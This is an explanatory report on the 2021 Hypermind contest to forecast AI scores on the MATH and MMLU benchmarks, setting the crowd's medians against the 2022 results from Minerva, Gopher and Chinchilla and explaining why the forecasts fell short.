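# The 2021 Hypermind contest to forecast AI scores on MATH and MMLU, and how it turned out

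## The contest, its two main benchmarks and the 2021 forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a prize contest on how fast artificial intelligence would improve. His research group commissioned it from Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate predictions. Participants had to forecast the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, used to compare AI systems. The two most important benchmarks for this report are MATH, which consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine.

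The first results were far above the forecasts. For June 2022, the participants' combined forecast was 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, and the best systems reached 50.3% and 67.5%. Whether the forecasters could reasonably have done better depends a good deal on which results the rules allowed, how the forecasters had to express their uncertainty, and what anyone could have known about the two benchmarks in the summer of 2021.

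### Who ran the contest and who paid

Steinhardt chose the six questions, and Hypermind recruited the forecasters and collected their entries. One question was about MATH, one was about MMLU, and two were about computer vision tests. The other two were about the computing power that countries and organisations put into AI, and one of these compared the largest machine-learning experiments in the United States with those in China. Each question had four versions, one per year, so a participant could make up to 24 forecasts.

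Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), his account of the first results, that each question had a $5,000 prize pool spread over four years, for a total of $30,000. The combined prizes for all questions rose from $3,000 for the 2022 forecasts to $12,000 for the 2025 forecasts. Entry opened in August 2021 and closed at the end of September. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the average participant stood to earn about $80 per benchmark over the four years.

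Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker with a programme on the risks of advanced AI, funded the contest. Steinhardt has confirmed this, and he guesses that Open Philanthropy paid Hypermind directly and made no grant to him. The payment was probably the $147,180 contract for forecasts on AI development, awarded in March 2021, that is listed in Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting*. This is an inference from dates and themes, because the entry does not mention the contest and Hypermind ran another AI competition with Open Philanthropy's money that spring. According to ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023*, that competition ran from 16 February to 9 April 2021 and had 26 questions and a purse of almost €6,000. Open Philanthropy also lists a second Hypermind contract, for $121,124, and its themes look like those of the spring competition.

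### What a forecaster had to enter

Participants entered a probability distribution rather than a single number, so each forecast assigned a likelihood to every possible score.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the best MATH score in June 2022 is equally likely to be above or below 13%. That is her median. She gives the score a 5% chance of being below 8% and a 5% chance of being above 22%. Those two values are her 5th and 95th percentiles, and the range between them is her 90% interval. A score of 18% would be higher than she expected but well within that interval. A score of 30% would be in a range to which she had given almost no probability.

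Forecasters are well calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. Over many questions, about nine in ten results should fall inside their 90% intervals, so one result outside such an interval proves little about their calibration.

The forecaster could shade her stated probabilities to look confident or cautious. Forecasting platforms typically discourage this with a proper scoring rule, a payment rule under which she expects to earn the most by stating her true probabilities. Suppose she privately believes there is a 10% chance that the MATH score will end above 20%. A simple proper rule pays her $100 minus $100 times the square of her error, which is the distance between her stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the score passes 20% and as 0 if it does not.

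If she states 10%, she has one chance in ten of receiving $19 and nine chances in ten of receiving $99, for an average of $91. If she states 0%, her expected payment is $90, and if she states 30%, it is $87. In general, with a true belief q and a stated probability p, the expected loss is proportional to q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope in p is 2(p − q), so the loss is smallest when p equals q. A rule for whole distributions applies the same idea to all the possible scores at once.

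The example also shows that such a rule can penalize a mistake only slightly. A forecaster who ignores a one-in-ten possibility altogether loses an average of $1 out of $91.

Hypermind merges individual entries into a collective prediction, using what ActuIA calls collective intelligence algorithms. The figures people quote from the contest are medians of this combined distribution, the Hypermind crowd forecast. The distribution's width is a less reliable guide than its median to what the participants believed, because on some questions the entry form limited how wide a distribution they could draw.

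Participants could revise their 2021 forecasts for the later years. Steinhardt's second follow-up, *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), gives 14 August 2022 as the closing date of Hypermind's forecasts for June 2023, which was after the first results were available.

### MATH

Steinhardt's group had built both main benchmarks. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American competitions such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder AIME. Of these, 7,500 are for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and each has a difficulty level from 1 to 5.

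In one of the easier MATH problems, a boy has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can pick. The answer is seven: one pair of yellows and six pairs of two different colours. In a harder problem, the equation x² + 2x = i has two complex solutions, and the solver must find the product of their real parts, which is (1 − √2)/2. Such an answer is hard to guess, and MATH offers no options to choose from, so random guessing scores close to zero.

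Only the final answer is graded. Each solution puts its answer inside a marked box, and a program compares it with the correct answer, ignoring differences in notation such as 0.5 versus 1/2 or the same factors in a different order. A system therefore gets no credit for sound working that ends in a mistake, but full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues print an example of a model reaching a right answer this way.

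Their human comparison is small, and people retell it in different ways. They drew 20 problems at random from the test set and gave them to six university students, who had an hour and had to calculate by hand. A student who did not like mathematics solved 8 of the 20, or 40%. One who was ambivalent about it solved 13, and two who liked it solved 14 and 15. The last two solved 18 each, or 90%. One of them had earned a perfect AMC 10 score and competed in the US national olympiad several times, and the other had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In their introduction, Hendrycks and colleagues mention only the lowest and highest scores, and describe the 40% scorer as a computer science PhD student.

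The claim that "a PhD student gets 40%" comes from one person's answers to 20 problems. Each problem is worth five percentage points, and the standard error is about eleven. The six students together solved 72% of their problems. Neither figure is an average for people in general. Steinhardt thought most people would score below 50%, which is plausible for the general public, but the six students' results can't confirm it.

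In 2021, language models, which are systems trained to continue text, scored far below all of these people. The ones that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The highest score came from a version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers had first trained it on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises and then on the MATH training problems. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2% when given eight solved examples and no special training.

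Size seemed to help very little. The smallest GPT-2 model, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues extended this trend and concluded that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. Accuracy had risen by about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, so gaining another 33 points would take some 26 further tenfold increases. The researchers concluded that bigger versions of existing models would not solve MATH in the foreseeable future and that progress would need new algorithms.

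The researchers also tested whether models did better when they wrote out their steps, as people do, a technique that later became important. The accuracy of the best GPT-2 model fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote a full solution before its answer. The researchers suspected that early mistakes led to more mistakes in later steps. Another GPT-2 model was given the entire correct solution except the final answer, and still got only about 40% of the answers right. The researchers wrote that once models were no longer thrown off by their own text, writing out the steps could in principle raise accuracy.

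A forecaster who read this paper closely in August 2021 had good reason for pessimism from the people who knew the benchmark best. In *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt recalls that at least one person told the group the dataset was pointless because it was too far beyond what machine learning could do, and that he had worried about the same thing.

### MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which was meant to last longer than earlier language benchmarks. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, the top models passed human performance within a year. SuperGLUE, a harder successor released in 2019, also lasted about a year. MMLU has 15,908 questions that students gathered from freely available sources, including practice material for graduate admission tests and the US medical licensing examination.

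Each question has four options. An easy mathematics item asks how many whole numbers there are from 25 to 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The correct answer is 76. A professional medicine item describes a 33-year-old man who had some bleeding during surgery to remove his thyroid, and gives his blood values afterwards. The candidate must work out which blood vessel the surgeons damaged.

Marking is simpler than for MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues look at the probabilities that a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and take the most probable letter as its answer. Random guessing scores 25%. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%, based on the scores of test-takers at the 95th percentile of the real exams (about 87% on the medical one)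 and on educated guesses where no such figures exist. Steinhardt later rounded this estimate to 90% as the mark of expert performance.

GPT-3 came in four sizes, and the three smaller ones scored at about the level of chance. The largest scored 43.9% "few-shot", meaning that it saw up to five solved examples in its prompt and received no further training. UnifiedQA scored 48.9% with 11 billion parameters, a small fraction of GPT-3's size. Its makers had trained it on other question-answering datasets. Both systems' scores varied widely by subject. GPT-3 got 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects were scientific subjects that involve calculation.

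Within about half a year, the same research group had thus reported nearly opposite results on the two benchmarks. Meaningful progress on MMLU had begun only recently, with increased scale, and better training had brought further gains. On MATH, scale appeared to make almost no difference. Forecasters could reasonably expect MMLU scores to rise and MATH scores to improve only slowly.

### What counted as a record

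Every benchmark question asked for the record score, the highest that an eligible system had reached by 30 June of the year in question. The rules survive in the wording of questions that Metaculus, another forecasting platform, opened in 2022 and intended to resolve identically. ("Resolution" is the forecasters' word for the ruling on which result counts as the answer.)

A score counted if it had appeared by the deadline in a paper or preprint, or through an official channel of an industry laboratory, such as a company research blog. The laboratory did not have to release the system. On MATH, developers could train a system in any way that did not use the test problems, including on the 7,500 training problems, and the system could write out intermediate steps before its answer. The MMLU rule was stricter and excluded any system that its developers had specifically trained on MMLU data.

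Steinhardt himself judged doubtful cases on MATH, while those on MMLU were settled using the benchmark's public leaderboard. His position was unusual because he had also co-authored both benchmarks and sponsored the forecasts. This would have mattered more with vaguer questions, but a published percentage usually leaves little to interpret, and he expected this.

Under the contest's rules, forecasters were predicting record scores, which cannot fall, so a sensible forecast gives no probability to scores below the current record. The record is also the best score from any laboratory in the world, so a single team working hard on mathematics could determine the outcome even if everyone else made little progress. Forecasters therefore had to predict what laboratories would choose to work on, as well as what was technically possible.

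### The forecasts

Steinhardt published the first forecasts on 18 August 2021 in the post *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*. The table combines that post's MATH figures for years after 2022 with the 2022 medians he reported the following summer.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Record in August 2021 | 6.9% | 43.9% to 53.9%, depending on which systems count |
| Median forecast for 30 June 2022 | 12.7% | 57.1% |
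| Median forecast for 30 June 2023 | 21% | no figure in the text |
| Median forecast for 30 June 2024 | 31% | no figure in the text |
| Median forecast for 30 June 2025 | 52% | no figure in the text |

*AI Forecasting One Year In* gives only the 2022 median for MMLU in its text and shows the later years in a chart based on Hypermind's dashboard. The MATH figures for 2023 to 2025 date from mid-August, six weeks before entries closed, so the crowd's forecasts may have changed slightly after that.

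Accounts of the contest differ on MMLU's starting point, which they put at 44%, 49.8% or 53.9%. The 44% is GPT-3's few-shot score, rounded up. The 53.9% is GPT-3's score after fine-tuning, which means extra training on example questions. The 49.8% matches no system on the leaderboard and is probably UnifiedQA's 48.9% with two digits swapped.

Which of these scores counted as the record depends on the ban on MMLU training data. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on a mixture that included some of MMLU's own practice questions. If the fine-tuned GPT-3 was also trained on those questions, the contest's rules would have excluded it, and UnifiedQA's 48.9% would have been the score to beat. The choice affects how bold the median forecast of 57.1% looks, since it is 13 points above the lowest starting figure but only 3 above the highest.

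On MATH there is no such doubt, and the crowd was more optimistic than the final outcome suggests. Each median is about 1.5 to 1.8 times the one before, so the participants expected nearly steady exponential growth. They had clearly not just extended the trend in the MATH paper, where scores rose 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Even their first-year forecast of 12.7% assumed that somebody would find a better method, since reaching it on that trend would have taken a model with some 50 trillion parameters, around 300 times as many as GPT-3 had.

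Steinhardt found this hard to believe. He had expected MATH to stay difficult for years, and wrote that a system that solved more than half of the problems would impress him a good deal. He noted that the crowd's trend would reach 80% by about 2028, and wrote that this "still just seems wild to me". He wondered how the forecasters were reasoning, but said he now expected more progress over the next four years than he had before.

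## MATH in June 2022: 12.7% forecast, 50.3% reached

The 12.7% forecast was far too low, but most of the evidence available in 2021 pointed to an even lower score. Laboratories could raise their scores on most other text benchmarks of the time just by building larger models. Larger models helped much less on MATH, and Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that building them would not be enough.

Their estimate that a score of 40% would take 10³⁵ parameters was a long extrapolation from four GPT-2 models, the largest only 15 times the size of the smallest. But even if each tenfold increase in size had added twice as many points as they measured, 40% would still have taken around 10²² parameters (a recalculation from their figures), far too many for anyone to build. The conclusion that increasing size alone was not a practical way to reach 40% depended much more on the training data staying the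 same than on the exact slope.

There was a hint of this in the same paper. Pretraining GPT-2 models on mathematics exercises raised their accuracy by about a quarter, as much as making the model 15 times larger. In a revised version of the paper, a model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4% after training on the exercises, while a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters scored 5.2% without them. By that comparison, training on suitable text helped as much as a 130-fold increase in size.

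But these gains were about one percentage point. And when the researchers added three gigabytes of questions and answers from a mathematics website, one model's score fell from 6.2% to 6.0%. A careful reader could have concluded that training text mattered more than size. It would have been much bolder to predict that a large model trained on many mathematical web pages would soon solve half the problems.

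### How Minerva reached 50.3%

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz et al., 2022) describes Google's Minerva, a family of three language models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest scored 50.3% on MATH, working entirely in text without a calculator or any other software.

The researchers started from PaLM, a general-purpose language model that Google had presented in April 2022. The largest PaLM model has 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, and it scored 8.8% on MATH, below the 12.7% forecast. Its score was close to the 2021 trend, which gives about 10% when extended from the largest GPT-2 model to PaLM's size. The comparison is loose, because the GPT-2 models had been trained on MATH problems and PaLM had only seen a few examples in its prompt. Still, Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have been about right on the effect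 of size alone.

The Google researchers then trained PaLM further on 118 gigabytes of technical text, about half of it from 1.2 million scientific papers and the rest from web pages with mathematical notation. The models still learned to predict how a text continues. Programs that clean web pages for training often strip out the formatting and much of the mathematics with it, so x² may end up as x2. The Google team kept the formulas intact by searching the pages for the code that displays them. This extra training took 29 days for the largest model.

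At test time, the researchers placed four problems with worked solutions before each new problem. In one of the four, a man usually lifts two 20-pound weights 12 times, and the question is how many times he must lift two 15-pound weights to lift the same total weight. In the solution, the total is 480 pounds, so 30n = 480 and n = 16. This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, tends to make a language model write out its own working before it answers. Writing out the steps had lowered the best GPT-2 model's score in 2021.

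It is hard to tell how much of Minerva's score comes from chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought can't have been enough by itself, since PaLM scored below 9%, apparently with the same prompt. After the extra training, the largest Minerva model reached 33.6% with a single solution per problem.

The last step was majority voting. The researchers had the model write many solutions to the same problem, with some randomness in each, and submitted the answer that came up most often. Suppose it writes ten solutions to the weightlifting problem. Four end in 16, the correct answer, two end in 12, and the other four end in four different wrong numbers. A solution picked at random would be right 40% of the time, but the vote gives 16. The method works because wrong solutions tend to end in different answers, and it fails when many of them contain the same mistake.

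Voting raised the largest model's score from 33.6% to 50.3%. With the 62-billion-parameter model, a single random solution was right on 21.8% of the problems, and the vote over such solutions was right on 42.0%. Choosing the solution to which the model assigned the highest probability gave only 23.8%. The researchers drew up to 256 solutions per problem, though 64 already gave 97% of the accuracy they could get from large numbers.

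Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available language model. The table shows its score alongside those of PaLM and the three Minerva models.

| Model | One solution per problem | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% | not reported |
| OpenAI davinci-002 | 19.1% | not reported |
| Minerva, 8 billion | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| Minerva, 62 billion | 27.6% | 43.4% |
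| Minerva, 540 billion | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Voting made the forecast error much larger, but the error would have been large without it. With one solution per problem, the largest Minerva model still scored 21 points above the crowd's median forecast of 12.7%. Even the smallest, with less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, scored slightly above the median. The contest's rules did not exclude voting, though it arguably flatters the result, since a student sitting an exam hands in only one solution.

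The mathematical text did more than anything else to break the old trend. It added almost 25 points between PaLM and Minerva models of the same size, with one solution per problem. It also made the 2021 approach of training on MATH's own practice problems look obsolete. That training raised the smallest PaLM model's score from 1.5% to 5.6%, about where the GPT-2 models had been, but slightly lowered the smallest Minerva model's score, from 14.1% to about 13%. The Minerva model had apparently already learned from ordinary technical writing what it could have learned from the practice problems.

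With this training, size began to matter again. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters added 13.5 points, nearly twice the best total score of 2021, and going from 62 to 540 billion added another 6. Lewkowycz and colleagues examined 216 problems that exactly one of the two smaller models got right and on which both models had a fairly clear majority vote. The 62-billion model was right on 201 of them. The 8-billion model had failed on these mainly through faulty reasoning (82 cases) or miscalculation (70 cases), so the larger model was better at both. The near-flat line in the 2021 paper came from models that knew too little mathematics for extra size to help much, so it was a poor guide to how models with better training would improve.

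The result depended only partly on the new algorithms that Hendrycks and colleagues had called for. The model used PaLM's design, and its extra training applied the same method to different text. Majority voting and chain-of-thought prompting were new, but both are simple, and the 2021 paper had already tried a version of the second. Two of the Google researchers, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022), wrote in the company's announcement, *Minerva*, that many people still expected progress to need major advances in model design, external tools or "a more profound paradigm shift". If that view was common in June 2022, it is hard to blame forecasters for holding it ten months earlier.

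Forecasters also could not have read about most of the ingredients. PaLM was not public when entries closed in September 2021, and the papers that Lewkowycz and colleagues cite for chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting are from 2022. Forecasters could have known that few teams had tried hard on MATH, that the benchmark was only months old, and that the one experiment with better training text had succeeded. These were reasons to forecast a wide distribution more than a high median.

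The recipe also worked outside Google. *Llemma* (2023) describes an openly available model made by further training Code Llama, a model for writing software, on mathematical material. Its developers also used majority voting. The model did better than all other open models of its time, so Minerva's score probably didn't depend on anything peculiar to Google's systems.

### Checks on the score

A score so far above the forecast could mean that the model had seen the answers. MATH's problems come from public competitions, and some of them are on the web.

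Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for signs that the 62-billion-parameter model had memorized solutions. They took 100 problems that it had solved with especially clear majorities, compared them with the web pages in its training text, and read the 250 closest matches. None contained any of the problems. They also changed either the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had solved, and its accuracy was not consistently higher on the originals than on the altered versions. Finally, they discarded the model's solutions that closely resembled the official ones, and the score after voting changed little.

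These checks are small, and they did not cover the model that set the record. But for memorisation to account for the whole gap between the 12.7% forecast and Minerva's 50.3%, about three-quarters of Minerva's correct answers would have to be memorised. The checks found no sign of memorisation on that scale.

A better-documented problem is that some solutions reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning. The researchers read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 problems and estimated that about 8% of its right answers came from wrong or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% on the hardest level. Subtracting 8% of the right answers would lower Minerva's score from 50.3% to about 46%, though such answers get full credit on MATH.

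The grading program also affects the score slightly, because it has to recognise when differently written formulas are equivalent. Checking this algebraically added about one point to Minerva's scores. *Skywork-Math* (2024), a later paper on training models for mathematics, reports differences of up to 5% between grading programs on MATH, so a stricter program might have given Minerva a score in the mid-forties. None of these corrections brings the result close to the 12.7% forecast.

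### How large the miss was

In percentage points, the result was 37.6 above the Hypermind crowd forecast, or about four times as high. The crowd had expected the record to rise by 5.8 points from its level of 6.9%. It rose by 43.4 points, more than seven times as much. (These figures, and the others in this part, are simple calculations from the published scores and medians.)

A forecaster who is unsure can reasonably give a median that misses by a lot, but the crowd also gave very little chance to scores above about 20%. If 20% was roughly the crowd's 95th percentile, that percentile was about 7 points above the median, and the result was five times as far above it. On a logarithmic scale, which suits a quantity that the crowd expected to grow exponentially, the result was still about three times as far from the median as the 95th percentile was. The 20% figure is approximate because it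 comes from a curve in a chart, but an error of a few points would change little.

The crowd had treated a score this far outside its 90% interval as practically impossible, so the miss is much stronger evidence of poor calibration than a score just outside the interval would have been. Forecasts that individual participants published, such as Eli Lifland's, were also too low.

The crowd's median forecast was 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025. Assuming steady growth between those dates, the forecasts imply a score of 50.3% in early June 2025, so Minerva reached it about 35 months early. Its score with one solution per problem, 33.6%, corresponds to late summer 2024 and was still about 26 months early.

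This last measure makes the forecasters look better than the other two do, and it seems the most informative. When the best score was under 7%, they expected AI to solve half of MATH within four years. They underestimated how quickly it could happen. Nearly all of the improvement they expected over four years came in one publication.

### The deadline

Google's announcement, by Dyer and Gur-Ari, is dated 30 June 2022, the last day for results to count. SiliconANGLE (2022), a technology news site, reported on it the same day. The paper is also from June and may have gone online slightly before the announcement. Either one was enough under the contest's rules. Steinhardt was told that the timing was a coincidence.

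Both the paper and the announcement give 6.9% as the best published score before Minerva. This was still the GPT-2 result from March 2021, so nobody had published a better one in almost 16 months. Drori and colleagues had reported results on only 90 MATH problems, and the Google researchers did not consider the results comparable. If the deadline had been a few days earlier, the official result would have been 6.9%, the lowest possible since a record can't fall. The crowd's median would then have been 5.8 points too high, and the forecasters would have seemed, if anything, too optimistic about AI.

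In the last week of June 2022, the published record on MATH was 6.9%, but a publicly available model could do almost three times as well. OpenAI's davinci-002 scored 19.1% with four worked examples in the prompt and one solution per problem. That was well above the crowd's median forecast and near the top of the range the crowd considered plausible, but it had not counted because no one had published the score before Lewkowycz and colleagues did. Forecasters were predicting published records, which lagged behind what the models could do for most of the contest's first year.

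An earlier deadline in the first year would only have delayed the forecasters' large miss until 2023. Their median forecast for June 2023 was 21%, and the result recorded on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 69.6%. Having four dates instead of one made the contest less sensitive to the timing of a single result, although only one of those dates had passed in the summer of 2022.

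The coincidence affects how to read the 12.7% forecast. The record had stood at 6.9% for more than a year before Minerva raised it by 43 points, so a forecast for one particular day was partly a forecast of when a laboratory would publish. Someone who knew exactly what Minerva could do, but not which week Google would announce it, could not have said whether the answer for 30 June would be 6.9% or 50.3%, neither of which was close to the crowd's median.

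A forecaster can allow for progress that comes in jumps. Suppose that in August 2021 she sees a 70% chance that no large laboratory publishes a serious attempt on MATH by the deadline and the record stays below 10%. She gives the other 30% to such an attempt, which she thinks is equally likely to score anywhere from 20% to 60%. Her median is below 10%, which is further than the crowd's from the actual result of 50.3%. But her 95th percentile is about 53%, so the result falls within her 90% interval. A result of 6.9% would not have surprised her either.

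Her numbers are invented, and it is easy to choose good ones after the fact. Hypermind's entry form also made it hard to combine two scenarios in one forecast. But the example shows why distance from the median is a poor test of a forecast when progress comes in jumps, and why the crowd's thin upper tail was a more serious fault than its low median. If Google had waited until July to publish its result, both forecasts would have looked acceptable, and the difference between them would not have shown until the following summer.

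## MMLU and the two vision benchmarks in June 2022

The crowd's forecast for MMLU was also too low, but by much less than its forecast for MATH. The median forecast was 57.1%, and the record on 30 June 2022 was 67.5%. This was outside the crowd's 90% interval, although the entry form may have kept the interval too narrow. The record rose twice, in December 2021 and March 2022. Both increases came from general-purpose language models built by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company.

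### Gopher

When the contest opened in August 2021, nobody had raised the MMLU record for most of a year. The best scores were from GPT-3 (43.9% few-shot, 53.9% fine-tuned) and UnifiedQA (48.9%). On 8 December 2021, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) presented Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that scored 60.0% with five solved examples in its prompt.

Gopher was only 1.6 times the size of GPT-3, and DeepMind trained it on the same amount of text, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This modest increase in size seems unlikely to explain a gain of 16 points over GPT-3's few-shot score.

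The training text was probably part of the reason. Rae and colleagues assembled 10.5 terabytes of web pages, books, news articles and code. They filtered out low-quality and repetitive pages, removed near-duplicates, and tuned the proportions of each kind of text to get the best test results. Books made up 27% of Gopher's training text, compared with 16% of GPT-3's.

But good text was not enough to make a small model score well. The researchers trained five smaller models on the same text, the largest with 7.1 billion parameters. On a multiple-choice reading exam for high-school pupils, that model scored 30.6%, only slightly better than guessing. GPT-3 scored 46.8% and Gopher 71.6%.

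Model size helped most in subjects such as medicine, the social sciences and the humanities, and least in mathematics and logic. On MMLU's high-school mathematics questions, Gopher did worse than at least one of the smaller models in the same family. Rae and colleagues concluded that size alone was unlikely to lead to a breakthrough on some kinds of mathematical problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues had concluded much the same about MATH. Most of MMLU's subjects depend more on knowledge than on calculation, so a general-purpose model could raise the MMLU record substantially without being much better at mathematics.

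The Gopher paper lists the crowd's forecasts next to the model's score, including 63.4% for June 2023. If the crowd expected steady growth between June 2022 and June 2023, it expected a score of 60% in mid-December 2022, about a year after Gopher reached it.

### Whether participants could still revise

Gopher passed the crowd's median for June 2022 less than four months after the contest opened. Entries had closed about ten weeks earlier, so participants could no longer change their 2022 forecasts.

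The published median is consistent with this. After 8 December, no sensible forecaster would have put the median for June 2022 below 60%, yet Steinhardt gave 57.1% as the crowd's forecast when he reported the results the following summer.

The 57.1% is therefore a forecast made nine months ahead and never updated. Gopher came out after the participants had made their forecasts, and by January any of them would presumably have given a higher number. If Hypermind had accepted revisions until the deadline, the median would have had to rise to at least 60% in December and at least 67.5% at the end of March, and the MMLU forecast would not have missed. This matters when comparing the contest with platforms where forecasters can revise continuously.

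According to the Gopher paper's appendix on computing and energy use, DeepMind trained the model over 920 hours in November and December 2020. A model that could score 60% on MMLU therefore existed about eight months before the contest opened, though DeepMind didn't publish it until a year after training it. The crowd's forecast for June 2022 was lower than the score one laboratory's model could already reach in August 2021.

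Participants could hardly have known this, but they could have reasoned that GPT-3 was more than a year old, that several other laboratories could afford to train a similar model, and that such work takes time to be published. This would have been a good reason to expect at least one large improvement before the deadline.

### What Chinchilla changed

Gopher's record lasted less than four months. On 29 March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) presented Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, or 67.5% according to the paper's abstract, and the contest used the lower figure.

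The improvement came from training a smaller model on more text with about the same amount of computation. Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a laboratory with a fixed amount of computation can use more tokens if it trains a smaller model. DeepMind had trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

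Most laboratories had until then put extra computing power mainly into size. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated in 2020 that a laboratory with ten times the budget should make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on varying amounts of text. In one of their three analyses they fitted this formula to the results:

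L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token. E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. With a fixed budget, reducing one of these terms increases the other, so the lowest total error comes from balancing them.

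All three analyses found nearly the same compromise, in which size and text grow about equally. With ten times the budget, each should increase by a factor of about 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement with the older rule to the training schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

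The analyses put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla tested this prediction. It did better than Gopher in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Chinchilla scored above 90% in US foreign policy, where GPT-3 had scored 69%.

Some of the gain could come from leaked test questions, since Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text as Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues raise this problem for tests that measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, but consider it less serious for MMLU. The gain was also spread over 51 subjects, which is consistent with a generally better model, though leaked questions could span many subjects too.

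Correctly predicting the growth of computing budgets would have helped a forecaster little. By the 6ND approximation, Gopher took about 1.6 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3, and Chinchilla took a little under twice as much as GPT-3. The few-shot score rose by almost 24 points from GPT-3 to Chinchilla. Most of that gain probably came from better training text and a better balance between the amount of text and the size of the model. Nobody had published the finding about balance when entries closed.

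### What a trend line would have predicted

A participant in August 2021 could have ignored all such details and drawn a straight line through the published scores. The difficulty is which scores to use. GPT-2, from February 2019, scored 32.4% on MMLU, which gives an earlier starting point. The table extends several possible lines to 30 June 2022, using the dates on MMLU's public leaderboard for the later models. (The predictions are simple calculations.)

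| Scores used for the line | Prediction for June 2022 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 few-shot in July 2020, and UnifiedQA's score as the standing record in August 2021 | 53% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3 in July 2020, still the record in August 2021 | 54% |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 few-shot | 59% |
| GPT-2 and UnifiedQA | 66% |
| GPT-2 and fine-tuned GPT-3 | 83% |

The first two lines include the months without improvement before the contest and give scores below the crowd's median of 57.1%. The other three stop at the last improvement in 2020, and all give scores above the median. One of them is within two points of the actual result, but forecasters in August 2021 had no evidence that it was the right one to choose.

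The crowd's median was thus a reasonable forecast given the published scores. A forecaster who took the flat record at face value would have gone lower, while one who suspected that laboratories had not published much lately would have gone higher and been right. The 30-point spread between the lines is a better guide to how uncertain a careful forecaster should have been, and the 67.5% result is near its middle.

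### How the miss differed from the one on MATH

The crowd underestimated progress on MMLU, but by less than on MATH. If UnifiedQA's 48.9% was the record to beat, the crowd expected a rise of 8.2 points and the actual rise was 18.6, or 2.3 times as much. On MATH, the actual rise was more than seven times what the crowd expected. At the pace implied by the forecasts for 2022 and 2023, the MMLU record would have reached 67.5% in about February 2024. Chinchilla reached that score some 23 months earlier, while Minerva was about 35 months early on MATH.

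Progress on MMLU was only slightly smoother than the single jump on MATH. The MMLU record had not changed since at least October 2020, and then one laboratory raised it twice in 111 days. The crowd would have looked too optimistic if the deadline had been in November 2021, and its median would have been less than three points too low if the deadline had been in February 2022.

A more important difference is that a laboratory could break the MMLU record without taking a special interest in MMLU, because a better general-purpose model was likely to score higher on it. DeepMind, for example, tested Gopher on 152 tasks, which included MMLU's 57 subjects. To predict the MMLU record, forecasters mainly had to judge how quickly language models would improve and when laboratories would publish them. For MATH, they also had to guess whether a large laboratory would train a model specifically on mathematics.

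The crowd underestimated progress on MMLU by much less than on MATH, but the MMLU error is more informative about AI in general. One team's choice of project could account for the MATH result, while the MMLU result reflects progress in ordinary language models.

### The two vision benchmarks

The other two benchmark questions were about computer vision, and on both of them the crowd did fairly well.

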